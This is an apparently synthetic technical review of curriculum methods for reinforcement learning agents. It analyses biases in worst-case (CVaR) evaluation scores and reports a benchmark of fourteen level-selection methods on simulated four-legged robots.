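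In Minigrid, SFL uses more than seven steps to choose levels for every step the agent learns from. This takes only 2.2 seconds out of about 38, because the simulator runs up to 25,000 mazes in parallel and the scoring steps involve no learning calculations. In a simulator that can run only a few levels at a time, the same procedure could take several times as long as the training. The comparison therefore depends heavily on whether methods get the same running time or the same number of environment steps. *Dreaming in Code for Curriculum Learning in Open-Ended Worlds* gives all methods the same number of environment steps in the survival game Craftax, so SFL gets fewer learning updates.

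Randomness in the environment can also make SFL keep selecting levels where the agent has nothing to learn. If a level's outcome is decided by a coin toss that the agent cannot influence, its success rate stays at 0.5, so its learnability stays at the maximum. *Dreaming in Code* describes this weakness and suggests adding a measure of how fast the success rate is changing, which would be zero for the coin toss.

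For tasks with graded results, Monette and colleagues propose a generalised learnability:

score of level λ = σ_λ · N(μ_λ | μ, σ²)

Here μ_λ and σ_λ are the mean and standard deviation of the agent's returns on the level. N is the bell curve with centre μ and variance σ², both calculated from the average returns of all the levels in the buffer. The first factor is larger for levels with inconsistent results, as p(1 − p) is. The second reduces the score of levels that are unusually easy or hard, because some levels where agents did very badly also had highly variable returns. In Craftax, SFL and NCC performed about equally well with this score. The score still assumes a deterministic environment, so it does not solve the coin-toss problem.

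Mead and colleagues found that SFL performed poorly even in deterministic mazes with a clear goal when some of the mazes required a key. PLR with their MNA score was the best of the replay methods. They suggest that an episode's final outcome gives too little information when a small group of levels requires an extra skill. An agent that finds the key and then runs out of time gets the same zero as one that never looks for it, but MNA can differ between the two. The researchers tested this only on hand-designed mazes, so the result suggests limits on where SFL works well but does not directly contradict its CVaR results.

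### Who else has run the test

The SFL paper introduced the method, JaxNav and the CVaR test. The NCC study is only partly independent of it, because Rutherford, Beukman and Foerster worked on both. The studies also share code and tend to use similar environments, so an error or a lucky choice in one could carry over to the next. This is a more plausible concern than bias towards SFL, because the NCC study reports that another method beat SFL, and the paper on key mazes, which shares three authors with the SFL paper, also reports a bad result for it.

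Cho, Im and colleagues (2025), in *TRACED*, provide a check from a separate group, at the Gwangju Institute of Science and Technology. Their method follows ACCEL's loop but changes the score:

score = PVL + a · (prediction error) + b · (co-learnability)

The prediction error comes from a second network that predicts what will happen after each action. It is included on the theory that PVL misses regret caused by misunderstanding how the environment works. Co-learnability measures how much the estimated difficulty of the replayed levels falls after the agent trains on a given level. The constants a and b weight these two additions.

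Cho and colleagues ran the CVaR test in four-robot JaxNav. TRACED matched SFL and beat robust PLR at every α they reported, without measuring success rates to choose its levels. This again puts SFL ahead of robust PLR and suggests that a better estimate of regret can close the gap. The evidence is thin, though. They trained only three agents per method, so a "comparable" score could hide a real difference. They also trained for 4,550 updates, a fifth of the original 22,850, partly because SFL had already shown a strong lead by that stage. Their main maze experiments used hand-designed and generated test mazes and did not include SFL.

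Furelos-Blanco and colleagues ran the test without including SFL. On the worst problems, as on the hand-designed ones, robust PLR and ACCEL were far ahead of DR when few of the random training problems were solvable, and DR caught up when most were. A curriculum's advantage on the worst problems can therefore depend on how many unsolvable problems the random generator produces, and a generator that produces fewer may work as well as a curriculum. With branching tasks, however, robust PLR beat DR on the worst problems even though DR was slightly ahead on the hand-designed set. Beyond mazes and wheeled robots, Gilewicz and colleagues have tested learnability on four-legged robots.

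Other new maze methods have still been evaluated only with the older kind of test. *Active Curriculum Refinement for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains agents on mazes with up to 60 blocks, the same limit as in the SFL experiments, and tests them on ten hand-made layouts. Its method, PATH, has a mean success rate of up to 98%, against about 80% for ACCEL and PLR. ACCEL nevertheless has a nearly perfect interquartile mean, so most of its failures must lie in the lowest quarter of its results. Running PATH's agents on 10,000 random solvable mazes would be easy and would show whether PATH's advantage extends to the worst of them.

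## How the numbers of levels, episodes and seeds bias a tail score

The published rankings on the worst levels mostly come from 10,000 levels, ten ranking episodes per level and five or ten training seeds. Each of these numbers affects the CVaR score. With too few episodes, the score can be too low or too high, depending on how researchers use the episodes. With too few levels, it tends to be too high. Training agents on more seeds doesn't correct either error.

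### Ranking and scoring on the same episodes

A *same-pass estimate* of CVaR uses the same episodes to rank the levels and to score them. It is too low on average because bad luck puts some levels among those with the lowest measured rates.

Suppose an agent's true success rate is 0.5 on every level, so its true CVaR is 0.5 at any α. If it plays each level four times, it will fail all four episodes on about 1 level in 16 and succeed exactly once on about 4 in 16. The worst quarter of the levels, 4 in every 16, then consists of the one with no successes and three of those with one success. The estimated CVaR at α = 0.25 is therefore (0 + 3 × 0.25)/4 ≈ 0.19.

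| Episodes per level | Same-pass CVaR at 25% | Same-pass CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.19 | 0 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.09 |
| 100 | 0.44 | 0.37 |
| True value | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The error is larger at 1% because such a small tail includes only the unluckiest levels. The error shrinks slowly, with the square root of the number of episodes. Getting within 0.01 of the true value at α = 25% would take about 4,000 episodes per level.

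Equally hard levels are an extreme case, because their ranking depends only on chance. If the true success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the true CVaR at 25% is 0.125. The same-pass estimate is 0.091 with ten episodes and 0.121 with 100. Increasing the episodes tenfold cuts the error about ninefold in this case, compared with threefold when all levels are equally hard.

Banks have the same problem when they estimate a portfolio's risk. They simulate many possible futures for the market, then run further simulations within each future to estimate the portfolio's value. The futures correspond to levels and the inner simulations to episodes. *Nested Simulation in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (Gordy and Juneja, 2008) shows that noise in the inner simulations usually makes large losses look more common than they are. Under smoothness assumptions, this bias is inversely proportional to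 the number of inner simulations, much as in the example with evenly spread success rates.

### Scoring on fresh episodes

The *re-scored estimate* of Rutherford and colleagues uses fresh episodes to score the tail levels, so bad luck during ranking doesn't carry over into the score. That bad luck still affects which levels end up in the tail.

Suppose agent F never solves 1% of the levels and solves each of the others 90% of the time. Its true CVaR at 1% is 0. With one ranking episode per level, F fails on the 1% it can never solve and, by bad luck, on another 9.9%, so 10.9% of all levels tie for last place. If the researchers choose 1% of all levels at random from this group, F can never solve only about one in eleven of the chosen levels. It solves the rest 90% of the time in the fresh episodes, so the re-scored estimate is about 0.82.

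With m ranking episodes, the share of levels without a success is 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.1ᵐ, which gives these results for a large sample:

| Ranking episodes | Levels with no success | Share of those that F never solves | Re-scored CVaR at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.9% | 9% | 0.82 |
| 2 | 1.99% | 50% | 0.45 |
| 3 | 1.10% | 91% | 0.08 |
| 4 | 1.01% | 99% | 0.01 |

The same-pass estimate is 0 in every row, which is correct. Fresh episodes make the score worse in this example.

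Ten ranking episodes are more than enough for F because its bad levels are so different from the rest, but they are too few for an agent that succeeds 50% of the time on 1% of levels and 80% of the time on the others. Most of that agent's lowest-ranked levels are ordinary ones on which it was unlucky, so its re-scored CVaR at 1% is 0.69, while the true value is 0.50.

### Why the truth lies between the two estimates

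For any fixed set of levels, the same-pass estimate is on average no higher than the true CVaR, and the re-scored estimate is on average no lower. Let W be the k levels with the lowest true success rates, where k is the number of levels in the tail. The true CVaR, T, is the average true success rate on W.

The same-pass estimate is the average measured success rate on the k levels with the lowest measured rates. No k levels have a lower measured average, so the estimate cannot be higher than the measured average on W. Measured rates on W are correct on average, so the expected measured average on W is T. The expected same-pass estimate is therefore at most T.

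The re-scored estimate uses the ranking episodes to choose k levels and fresh episodes to score them. Because the fresh episodes are independent of that choice, the expected score of the chosen levels is their true average. No k levels have a true average below T, so the expected re-scored estimate is at least T.

Together these give

E[same-pass estimate] ≤ T ≤ E[re-scored estimate]

van Hasselt (2013), in *Estimating the Maximum Expected Value*, proves both halves for the related problem of estimating the value of the single best option, where the signs are reversed. Choosing the option with the highest measured value and reporting that value overstates the maximum, and measuring the chosen option again understates it. The second estimate is unbiased if every option is equally good, because then no choice can be wrong.

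The table shows the gap between the two estimates for several agents, assuming a large sample of levels:

| True success rates | α | Ranking episodes | Same-pass | Truth | Re-scored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 on every level | 25% | 4 | 0.19 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.4 on a quarter of levels, 0.6 on the rest | 25% | 4 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.51 |
| Spread evenly from 0 to 1 | 25% | 10 | 0.09 | 0.125 | 0.16 |
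| 0.5 on 1% of levels, 0.8 on the rest | 1% | 10 | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| 0 on 1% of levels, 0.9 on the rest (agent F) | 1% | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.45 |

The agent in the first row does better on its worst quarter of levels than the agent in the second (0.50 against 0.40), but both estimates are slightly higher for the second agent. Four episodes per level are too few to compare these two agents.

Averaging the two estimates would be almost exactly right for the evenly spread success rates, but in the first row it would give 0.34 instead of 0.50. Van Hasselt therefore advises against averaging and suggests calculating both estimates, since they are more likely to be accurate when they are close together. Neither method is always better. In one of his experiments, with 30 internet advertisements whose true click rates ranged from 2% to 5%, even the least biased form of fresh scoring had a larger bias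 than reporting the highest measured rate.

With a fixed number of success-or-failure episodes, no formula can estimate the lower of two success rates without bias for every possible agent. The expected value of any estimate is a polynomial in the true success rates, but the lower of the two rates is not, because its graph has a sharp corner where they are equal.

If method A's same-pass estimate is higher than method B's re-scored estimate by more than chance would explain, A is better on the tail of those levels. If the ranges between each method's two estimates overlap, the ranking may depend on the bias. Published studies generally report only one of the two estimates.

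The effect of this bias on Rutherford and colleagues' results depends on how clearly the worst levels differed from the rest. In JaxNav the difference was usually large, since random levels had an average learnability of only about 0.01 during training, while the agent in the fourth row would have an average of 0.16. Ten ranking episodes were therefore probably enough to identify most of the bad levels in JaxNav, but they may not be enough in an environment where agents succeed less consistently. The same caution applies to the scores of Monette and colleagues.

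### Failures missing from the sample

The bracketing proof applies only to the levels in the sample. Those levels may not represent what the generator produces, in which case the sample's tail score would differ from the generator's even if we knew the agent's exact success rate on every sampled level.

Suppose an agent fails on one type of level that makes up 1 in 10,000 of those the generator produces. The chance that 10,000 random levels include none of this type is (1 − 0.0001)^10,000, or about 37%. If none are included, researchers can't detect the failure from the sample, however many episodes the agent plays. They need about 30,000 levels for a 95% chance of including at least one of this type.

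Even when a sample includes levels the agent fails, it may include too few to fill the tail. The worst 0.1% of 10,000 levels is ten levels. Suppose an agent never solves 0.1% of the generator's levels and solves each of the others 90% of the time. Its true CVaR at 0.1% is 0. A sample of 10,000 contains ten levels the agent never solves on average, but some samples contain only seven. The worst ten levels then include three that the agent solves 90% of the time, which raises the score to 0.27. Samples with thirteen never-solved levels do not offset this increase, because the score cannot go below 0. Averaged over many samples, the score is about 0.11.

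This error favours the agent for any distribution of success rates. A formula that Li, Namkoong and Xia (2024), in *Evaluating Model Performance Under Worst-case Subpopulations*, use for losses can be rewritten for success rates:

CVaR_α = max over η of [ η − (1/α) · E(max(η − p, 0)) ]

Here p is the success rate on a random level and η is a cutoff. The best cutoff is the α-quantile of p. The CVaR of a sample replaces the expectation E with the sample average and uses the cutoff that maximizes the result for that sample. This maximum is at least as high as the same sample's value at the generator's best cutoff, which on average equals the generator's CVaR. The expected CVaR of a sample is therefore never below the generator's CVaR.

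Ranking errors and missing levels both make the re-scored estimate too high on average. They bias the same-pass estimate in opposite directions, so it may be above or below the generator's true CVaR.

Risk analysts have tried to correct this kind of optimism by resampling. A *bootstrap* recalculates the score on many new samples, each drawn with replacement from the levels already tested, so it can only repeat those levels. *Mitigating optimistic bias in entropic risk estimation and optimization* (2024) notes that bootstrap corrections for financial risk still tend to understate it, because the sample lacks extreme cases. When a sample of 10,000 levels contains no failures of a given type, it is more informative to say that such levels probably make up less than 3 in 10,000, the approximate 95% upper limit.

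Another approach is to fit a curve to the moderately bad results and extend it to the extreme ones. *Bias-Corrected Peaks-Over-Threshold Estimation of the CVaR* (Troop and Godin, 2021) does this because a plain average works poorly when few data points lie in the tail. Its bias correction lets the fit use more of the data, and the corrected estimator beat competing ones in the paper's experiments. Applying this method to levels would be risky because success rates cannot fall below 0, many of the worst may be exactly 0, and an agent's results on moderately hard mazes may not indicate how it handles a kind of maze missing from the sample. An adversarial search can look for such a maze directly, but it needs its own budget of search steps.

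### Cross-fitting

Cross-fitted CVaR is a re-scored estimate in which two complete passes over the levels, A and B, take turns at ranking and scoring. Here is an example with four levels, four episodes per pass and α = 25%, so that the tail is one level:

| Level | Successes in pass A | Successes in pass B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 of 4 | 3 of 4 |
| 2 | 2 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| 3 | 3 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 4 | 4 of 4 | 4 of 4 |

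Level 1 is worst in pass A, and its score in pass B is 0.75. Level 2 is worst in pass B, and its score in pass A is 0.5. The cross-fitted CVaR is the average of these two scores, 0.625. A same-pass estimate from all eight episodes would be 0.375, because level 2 is worst overall, with three successes.

Gilewicz and colleagues checked cross-fitting on 2,000 simulated levels, each with a true success rate of 0.5 and four episodes per pass. The same-pass CVaR at 25% was 0.19 and the cross-fitted CVaR was 0.49. This is the most favourable case for cross-fitting, because the ranking's choice of levels does not matter when all levels are equally hard. If a quarter of the levels had a true rate of 0.4 and the others 0.6, the cross-fitted estimate would average 0.51 instead of the correct 0.40.

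Swapping the passes makes the estimate less variable but does not reduce its bias, as *Addressing Maximization Bias in Reinforcement Learning with Two-Sample Testing* (2022) explains for the corresponding estimate of a maximum. The bias depends on the number of episodes used in each ranking. With four episodes per level in total, an even split ranks agent F's levels on two episodes and gives an expected score of 0.45. Ranking on three episodes and scoring on the fourth, with each episode used for scoring once, lowers the expected score to 0.08. Each rotation then scores levels on one episode instead of two, which can make the estimate more variable, but averaging over many tail levels limits this.

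Rerunning only the selected levels can take fewer episodes than a complete second pass. With eight episodes per level and α = 25%, researchers could rank all the levels on six episodes each and use the remaining quarter of the episodes to run each selected level eight more times. The second run is even smaller at α = 1%, where it covers only one level in a hundred. Cross-fitting has the advantage that its two complete passes provide scores at every α.

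There is also a theoretical argument for fresh scoring. Li and colleagues estimate how badly a prediction model could perform on any group that makes up at least a given share of the population. As with levels, they never observe a group's true average error, so they predict it from part of the data, use the predictions to pick out the worst group, and add a correction for the gap between predicted and actual errors in that group. When the group is exactly the required share of the sample, the predictions cancel and leave the group's average actual error on the held-out data, which for levels is the re-scored estimate.

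The corrected estimate can converge at the usual rate for an average even if the predictions improve more slowly. Small ranking errors do little harm because they mostly swap levels with similar success rates near the cutoff. But this result applies to large samples with increasingly accurate predictions, and the ranking errors are not small when the ranking comes from two or four episodes.

### What an interval covers

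A CVaR score can change if researchers repeat the episodes, draw new levels or train new agents. An error bar usually accounts for only some of these changes, so its meaning depends on which ones the researchers included when calculating it.

| Question | What to vary | Suitable interval |
|---|---|---|
| Would this agent score the same if it played these levels again? | Episodes | Spread across repeated passes |
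| Would this agent score the same on new levels from the generator? | Levels | Bootstrap over levels, with a new ranking each time |
| Would a new agent trained by this method score the same on these levels? | Training seeds | Interval over one score per agent |
| Would this method beat another with new agents and new levels? | Seeds and levels | Bootstrap over both |

Rutherford and colleagues report the standard error over training seeds, which addresses the third question. If all the agents play the same 10,000 levels, the spread between agents will not reveal a failure type that is missing from those levels.

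Gilewicz and colleagues compare methods using intervals from Welch t-tests, which use one score per training run and keep the levels fixed. For pairs of methods, they also bootstrap over levels to get an interval for the average difference in success rate, keeping the trained agents fixed. A difference that is clear in the bootstrap could therefore disappear with five new agents per method. Researchers could account for variation in both agents and levels by resampling them together, using the same resampled levels for both methods.

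With few seeds, even the interval over agents can be too narrow. If scores are roughly normal, a band of one standard error on each side of a five-seed average contains the method's true average only about 63% of the time. A 95% interval is 2.8 times as wide. If one training run in ten fails, a sample of five seeds will include no failures 59% of the time, and its standard error will then be too small. Bjorck, Gomes and Weinberger (2021), in *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?*, trained 40 agents on each of several simulated control tasks and found that in a walking task, a few runs that never learned to walk caused most of the variation.

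They also worked out how much of the uncertainty in an average score comes from training and how much from testing. For R trained agents with S test episodes each, the variance of the average is

A/R + E/(R·S)

where A is the variance between agents and E is the variance between episodes for a single agent. Extra episodes reduce only the second term. On the task with the most variable episodes, in which a simulated arm reaches for a target, A was about 35,200 and E about 176,200. With ten agents, going from 10 to 100 episodes each lowers the standard deviation of the average from 73 to 61. Training twenty agents and testing each for only 10 episodes would lower it to 51. On the walking task, the extra episodes make a difference of about 0.1%. Bjorck and colleagues conclude that more test episodes bring only minor gains, although they chose five tasks where the results of training varied unusually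 widely.

This advice does not apply to CVaR, because extra ranking episodes reduce bias as well as variance. If an agent solves every level half the time, its same-pass CVaR at 25% from four episodes will be about 0.19, however many agents the researchers train. A bootstrap over 2,000 levels would give a narrow 95% interval of roughly 0.18 to 0.20, far from the true value of 0.5.

Extra scoring episodes are less useful than extra ranking episodes. Suppose researchers select 100 of 10,000 levels and play each ten more times to score an agent. Even at a success rate of 0.5, the standard error from chance in those 1,000 episodes is only 0.016 for one agent's score and 0.005 for the average over ten agents. The error from selecting the wrong levels can be many times larger.

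### Splitting a fixed budget

Suppose researchers can run B ranking episodes per agent. They have to choose N levels and m episodes per level so that N × m = B. More levels reduce the variance of the score and make the sample more likely to include rare failures, while more episodes per level reduce ranking errors.

Gordy and Juneja solve this problem for financial risk by minimising the mean squared error, which is the variance plus the square of the bias. If the variance is V/N and the bias is b/m, then

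mean squared error = V/N + b²/m²

Substituting N = B/m and setting the derivative to zero gives

m = (2b²B/V)^(1/3) and N = B/m

The best number of episodes per level therefore grows with the cube root of the budget, and the best number of levels with its two-thirds power. With eight times the budget, the best allocation has twice as many episodes per level and four times as many levels. *Risk Quantification in Stochastic Simulation under Input Uncertainty* (2015) reaches the same scaling for CVaR and suggests estimating the unknown variances with a small pilot experiment.

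For an agent whose success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, V is about 0.068 and b about 0.375 at α = 25%. With 100,000 ranking episodes, the best split for the same-pass estimate is about 1,340 levels with 75 episodes each. This split gives a typical error of about 0.009, compared with 0.034 for 10,000 levels with ten episodes each. The re-scored estimate has a bias of about the same size in the opposite direction, so it would also benefit from more episodes per level.

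This calculation suits a large tail in which success rates change gradually, but it works poorly for rare failures. At α = 0.1%, 1,340 levels would put only one in the tail. Agent F never solves its bad levels, so a few episodes are enough to recognise them, and most of the budget should go towards more levels. *Nested Simulation Methods for Sobol' Index Estimation* (2026) finds something similar for a different statistic, the variance between scenarios. The best design uses more scenarios when most of the variation comes from differences between them rather than noise within them.

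A poor split can reverse a comparison between two agents. Suppose agent G solves every level 70% of the time, so its true CVaR at 1% is 0.7, while F's is 0. With 20,000 ranking episodes for each agent, their expected re-scored estimates are as follows:

| Levels | Ranking episodes per level | Agent F | Agent G | Apparent leader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20,000 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.70 | F |
| 10,000 | 2 | 0.45 | 0.70 | G |
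| 5,000 | 4 | 0.06 | 0.70 | G |
| 2,000 | 10 | 0.08 | 0.70 | G |
| 100 | 200 | 0.90 in 37% of samples, otherwise 0 | 0.70 | F in 37% of samples |

With one ranking episode per level, F leads because most of the levels selected for it are ordinary ones. F also leads when a sample of only 100 levels happens to contain none of the levels it can't solve. More seeds would not correct the first error, and they would not correct the second if the agents all failed on the same levels and played the same 100.

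Researchers can do better by dividing the episodes unevenly. *Sample Recycling for Nested Simulation with Application in Portfolio Risk Measurement* (2022) describes an earlier scheme that decides step by step how many inner simulations each scenario gets. In a simple version, agent F would play 15,000 levels once and then play three more episodes on each of the roughly 1,635 levels it failed. This uses about 19,900 episodes and leaves about 150 levels that F never solves, plus one or two that it can solve but failed all four times by chance. The expected re-scored estimate is about 0.03, better than any row of the table. However, a level that F solves one time in five would have a one-in-five chance of being dropped after the first episode.

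Using results from similar levels can also reduce the number of episodes needed. *Improved Convergence Rate of Nested Simulation with LSE on Sieve* (2023) explains that if the expected outcome varies smoothly enough across scenarios, about one inner simulation per scenario is sufficient, because a fitted curve can pool the results of neighbouring scenarios. This could work for terrain, where a slightly higher step is usually slightly harder, but it is less suitable for mazes, where one extra wall can close the only short route.

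A *jackknife* reduces the bias without running more episodes. A simple version calculates the same-pass estimate from all the episodes and from each half of them, then subtracts the average of the two half-size estimates from twice the full one. If the bias is proportional to 1/m, the half-size estimates have twice the bias, so the subtraction cancels it. For evenly spread success rates and ten episodes, the estimate rises from 0.091 to 2 × 0.091 − 0.067 ≈ 0.115, much closer to the true 0.125. If every level has a success rate of 0.5, the estimate rises from 0.30 to only 0.38, because the bias there shrinks more slowly than 1/m.

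*Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work* (Kurenkov and Kolesnikov, 2022) gives an example of an evaluation budget reversing a ranking in offline reinforcement learning, where agents learn from recorded data. It reanalyses results for a simulated hopping robot to estimate how well the best agent would score if a user could try only a certain number of trained agents. With a budget of one agent, behavioural cloning, which imitates the recorded actions, scored 1,794 and CQL, a more elaborate algorithm, scored 1,773. Behavioural cloning stayed ahead for budgets of up to four agents. With a budget of 30, CQL reached 2,832, while behavioural cloning had stopped at 2,179 because the original study had tried only three settings for it.

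Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's remedy, reporting scores at several budgets, would also work for CVaR, although the problem they studied was caused by the number of agents to choose from, not by errors in ranking levels. Researchers who have already run ten ranking episodes per level can repeat the calculation with only five of them. If the leading method changes or the scores move substantially, ten episodes may not be enough either. Researchers can also check whether they have enough levels by recalculating the scores on random halves of the sample, but this will not reveal a type of failure that is missing from the whole sample.

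## A comparison of fourteen curricula on simulated quadrupeds

In a benchmark published on 30 October 2026, Gilewicz and colleagues compared fourteen ways of choosing training levels on five simulated four-legged robots. They ranked each level on only four episodes. The benchmark tests whether results from mazes carry over to walking, and they mostly do not. SFL, which led on the worst levels in mazes and navigation, trails on the worst levels of most of the robots, and a simple curriculum from robotics practice does better.

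### Five robots on one kind of terrain

The robots are Unitree's Go1 and Go2, Google's Barkour vB, Boston Dynamics' Spot and W01-TEK, which comes from Wrocław University of Science and Technology. In each episode, the robot receives a random command to walk forwards at a certain speed, often while turning. It succeeds if it never falls and finishes far enough from its starting point (one metre for a robot of the reference size). An episode lasts 6 seconds, or 15.6 for Spot, whose top speed is low for its size. The policy receives no information about the ground, but the value function, which helps with training, receives the heights of 25 nearby points.

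Each level combines a slope, stairs, smooth bumps, gaps and blocks. At full difficulty, the slope can be 20° down or 18° up, the steps 8 cm down or 5 cm up, and the gaps 6 cm wide. The lengths scale with the robot's size. To make a level easier, the researchers multiply the size of every feature by a difficulty d between 0 and 1. At d = 0.25, a 4 cm step becomes 1 cm and a 12° slope becomes 3°.

All fourteen methods train the same network with the same learning algorithm. In each round, 32 copies of the robot attempt each of 256 levels. Training lasts 300 million steps for W01-TEK and a billion for the other robots. Training each method on each robot with five seeds took 350 runs and 306 hours of computing on H100 graphics cards.

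The methods had equal step budgets but did not get equal amounts of training. Those that store and replay levels spent a fifth to a quarter of their steps on episodes used only to score levels. PAIRED and its variants ran twice as many steps as the other methods because the second agent's steps did not count toward the budget.

### Separating the curriculum from the easy start

In this benchmark, ACCEL starts from almost flat levels (d = 0.1), while DR trains on random levels at full difficulty. If ACCEL beats DR, the reason could be its selection and editing of levels or its easy start. Gilewicz and colleagues added two controls to find out which. *DR-easy* trains only on random levels at d = 0.1, and *DR-mixed* draws a new d between 0 and 1 for every level. Neither control uses the agent's results to choose levels.

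The curriculum from robotics practice, which they call *Terrain-CL*, does use those results. It adapts a method from *Learning to Walk in Minutes Using Massively Parallel Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), in which a robot that walks past the edge of its terrain starts its next episode on a harder one. In the adapted version, 256 groups of 32 robots each keep one random level for the whole run, and only its difficulty changes:

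1. Each group starts at a random difficulty between 0 and 0.5, in steps of 0.1.
2. After each round, the difficulty rises by 0.1 if at least half of the group succeeded.
3. Otherwise, it falls by 0.1 if the robots covered less than half the distance that their commands called for, on average.
4. A group that passes its level at d = 1 moves to a random difficulty.

Suppose a group's level has 5 cm steps at full difficulty. At d = 0.4 the steps are 2 cm high, and if 16 of the 32 robots succeed, the next round has 2.5 cm steps. The rule tends to keep each group near the difficulty at which about half the robots succeed, where learnability is also highest. But it needs no buffer, and it makes a failed level easier instead of dropping it.

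The other methods are robust PLR, a modified SFL, ACCEL with three variants, and PAIRED with three variants. One ACCEL variant, *ACCEL-LP*, scores each level by learning progress, the rise in the agent's average return since its last visit to that level.

### Scores on W01-TEK, Go1 and Barkour

The table gives success rates in per cent, averaged over five agents. "Mean" is the average over 2,048 random levels at d = 0.25. "Tail" is the cross-fitted CVaR at 25% on the same levels. "Held-out" is the average over the separately built stairs, slopes, trenches, waves and blocks.

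| Method | W01-TEK mean | W01-TEK tail | W01-TEK held-out | Go1 mean | Go1 tail | Go1 held-out | Barkour mean | Barkour tail | Barkour held-out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DR | 84.5 | 84.6 | 52.5 | 34.9 | 27.4 | 30.2 | 20.9 | 13.4 | 22.3 |
| DR-easy | 90.2 | 89.3 | 55.4 | 61.6 | 60.4 | 38.6 | 59.5 | 48.4 | 28.3 |
| DR-mixed | 89.9 | 90.3 | 58.5 | 61.2 | 59.7 | 42.5 | 36.4 | 25.1 | 34.2 |
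| Terrain-CL | 87.7 | 88.0 | 58.9 | 62.3 | 60.9 | 45.8 | 60.1 | 51.9 | 42.8 |
| Robust PLR | 86.9 | 87.0 | 55.1 | 45.9 | 41.1 | 38.3 | 33.5 | 21.7 | 37.0 |
| SFL (modified) | 86.3 | 86.4 | 55.9 | 45.1 | 39.9 | 40.5 | 31.1 | 19.4 | 45.2 |
| ACCEL | 90.5 | 90.0 | 57.5 | 53.7 | 50.1 | 45.1 | 54.7 | 45.4 | 38.3 |
| ACCEL-LP | 89.9 | 89.2 | 55.3 | 64.0 | 63.7 | 40.4 | 59.0 | 49.2 | 30.1 |
| PAIRED | 81.7 | 81.3 | 50.4 | 28.9 | 20.5 | 37.3 | 23.0 | 14.6 | 27.1 |

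On Go1's random levels, Terrain-CL scores 27 points higher than DR, and DR-easy achieves almost all of that gain without a curriculum. The same is true on Barkour. The easy start also accounts for nearly all of Terrain-CL's advantage over DR on Go1's tail and most of it on Barkour's.

DR is at a disadvantage on these random levels because it rarely trains on anything like them. A full-difficulty level has all five features within a quarter of their range, which happens in only about one in a thousand draws (0.25⁵). In a billion steps on Go1, DR would train on about a hundred such levels out of some 104,000.

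But DR also does badly on the kind of levels it trains on. On 2,048 new random levels at full difficulty, Go1 agents trained with DR succeed 3.9% of the time, compared with 13.2% for DR-easy, whose agents never trained on a level above d = 0.1. The robot seems to learn little from practicing on terrain where it nearly always falls.

Terrain-CL's advantage over DR-easy is clearer on held-out terrain, where it leads by 7 points on Go1 and 14 on Barkour. Terrain-CL and DR-mixed both use the full range of difficulties, so comparing them shows roughly how much it helps to adapt the difficulty to the agent. On held-out terrain, Terrain-CL leads DR-mixed by 0.4 points on W01-TEK, 3.3 on Go1 and 8.6 on Barkour. On Barkour's tail, it scores twice as high as DR-mixed. Adapting the difficulty may not account for the whole gap, because Terrain-CL also returns to the same 256 levels throughout training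 while DR-mixed draws new ones.

SFL has the highest held-out score on Barkour, 45.2%, but succeeds on only 31.1% of the random levels and 19.4% of their tail. DR-easy has the opposite pattern. A researcher testing on Barkour would therefore choose SFL if they used only the held-out terrain but reject it if they used only random levels.

### Small gaps decide the random-level scores

Another of the benchmark's tests provides a fairly simple explanation for the reversal on Barkour. Gilewicz and colleagues tested one feature at a time on otherwise flat ground, increasing it until the robot succeeded less than half the time. For gaps, they tested widths of 1 cm to 6 cm. A limit of 0 means the robots succeeded less than half the time even at 1 cm.

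| Method | Go1: gap limit (cm) | Go1: mean at d = 0.25 | Barkour: gap limit (cm) | Barkour: mean at d = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACCEL-LP | 2.7 | 64.0 | 1.5 | 59.0 |
| Terrain-CL | 2.1 | 62.3 | 1.4 | 60.1 |
| DR-easy | 2.1 | 61.6 | 1.5 | 59.5 |
| DR-mixed | 2.0 | 61.2 | 0 | 36.4 |
| ACCEL | 0.8 | 53.7 | 1.0 | 54.7 |
| SFL (modified) | 0.2 | 45.1 | 0 | 31.1 |
| Robust PLR | 0 | 45.9 | 0 | 33.5 |
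| DR | 0 | 34.9 | 0 | 20.9 |

The methods that can cross small gaps are the ones that do well on random levels. DR-mixed learned to cross gaps on Go1 and is among the leaders there, but it did not learn to on Barkour and is far behind. At d = 0.25, the gaps are at most 1.5 cm wide. Every method in the table can handle each of the other features at the strengths found in these levels when it appears alone, so gaps probably explain the differences between the methods' results.

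This also suggests why easy levels help. At d = 0.1, gaps are at most 0.6 cm wide, so a robot can probably cross them and learn to handle slightly wider ones. At full difficulty, three-quarters of levels have gaps wider than 1.5 cm.

The held-out trenches are at least 5 cm wide, far wider than Go1 or Barkour can cross, so skill at crossing small gaps probably doesn't help there. Performance on the held-out terrain depends on handling large steps, slopes and blocks. SFL trained at full difficulty, and its Barkour agents can climb 4.4 cm steps and cross 4.0 cm blocks, compared with 3.5 cm and 3.0 cm for DR-easy.

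Gaps may matter partly because of how the simulator represents them. For a robot of the reference size, it stores the height of the ground only every 5 cm, so a 1 cm gap probably becomes scattered pits instead of a narrow trench. A robot that fails on these pits might do better on a real 1 cm crack.

### What the worst quarter measures

On W01-TEK, DR scores 84.6% on its worst quarter of levels and 84.5% overall. A true CVaR cannot exceed the mean, so the 0.1-point difference must come from chance. Seven of the fourteen methods score slightly higher on their supposed worst quarter than on all levels.

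One possible reason is that four episodes are too few to rank the levels. Suppose a quarter of the levels had a true success rate of 0.80 and the rest 0.86. The mean would be 0.845 and the true CVaR 0.80, but ranking on four episodes would give an expected score of 0.84, which hides nearly all of the difference. The test would still detect a small group of much harder levels. If 5% of the levels had a success rate of 0.4 and the rest 0.87, the expected score would be about 0.79, well below the mean of 0.85.

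There is good evidence that failures at this difficulty have little to do with the terrain. Even on flat ground, DR's W01-TEK agents succeed only 87.3% of the time, and the terrain at d = 0.25 lowers that rate by about 3 percentage points. When tested on one feature at a time, they can cross gaps of 5.4 cm and climb steps of 4 cm, while the random levels contain gaps of at most 1.5 cm and upward steps of at most 1.25 cm. The tail score on W01-TEK is therefore mostly a second measurement of how well the robot walks.

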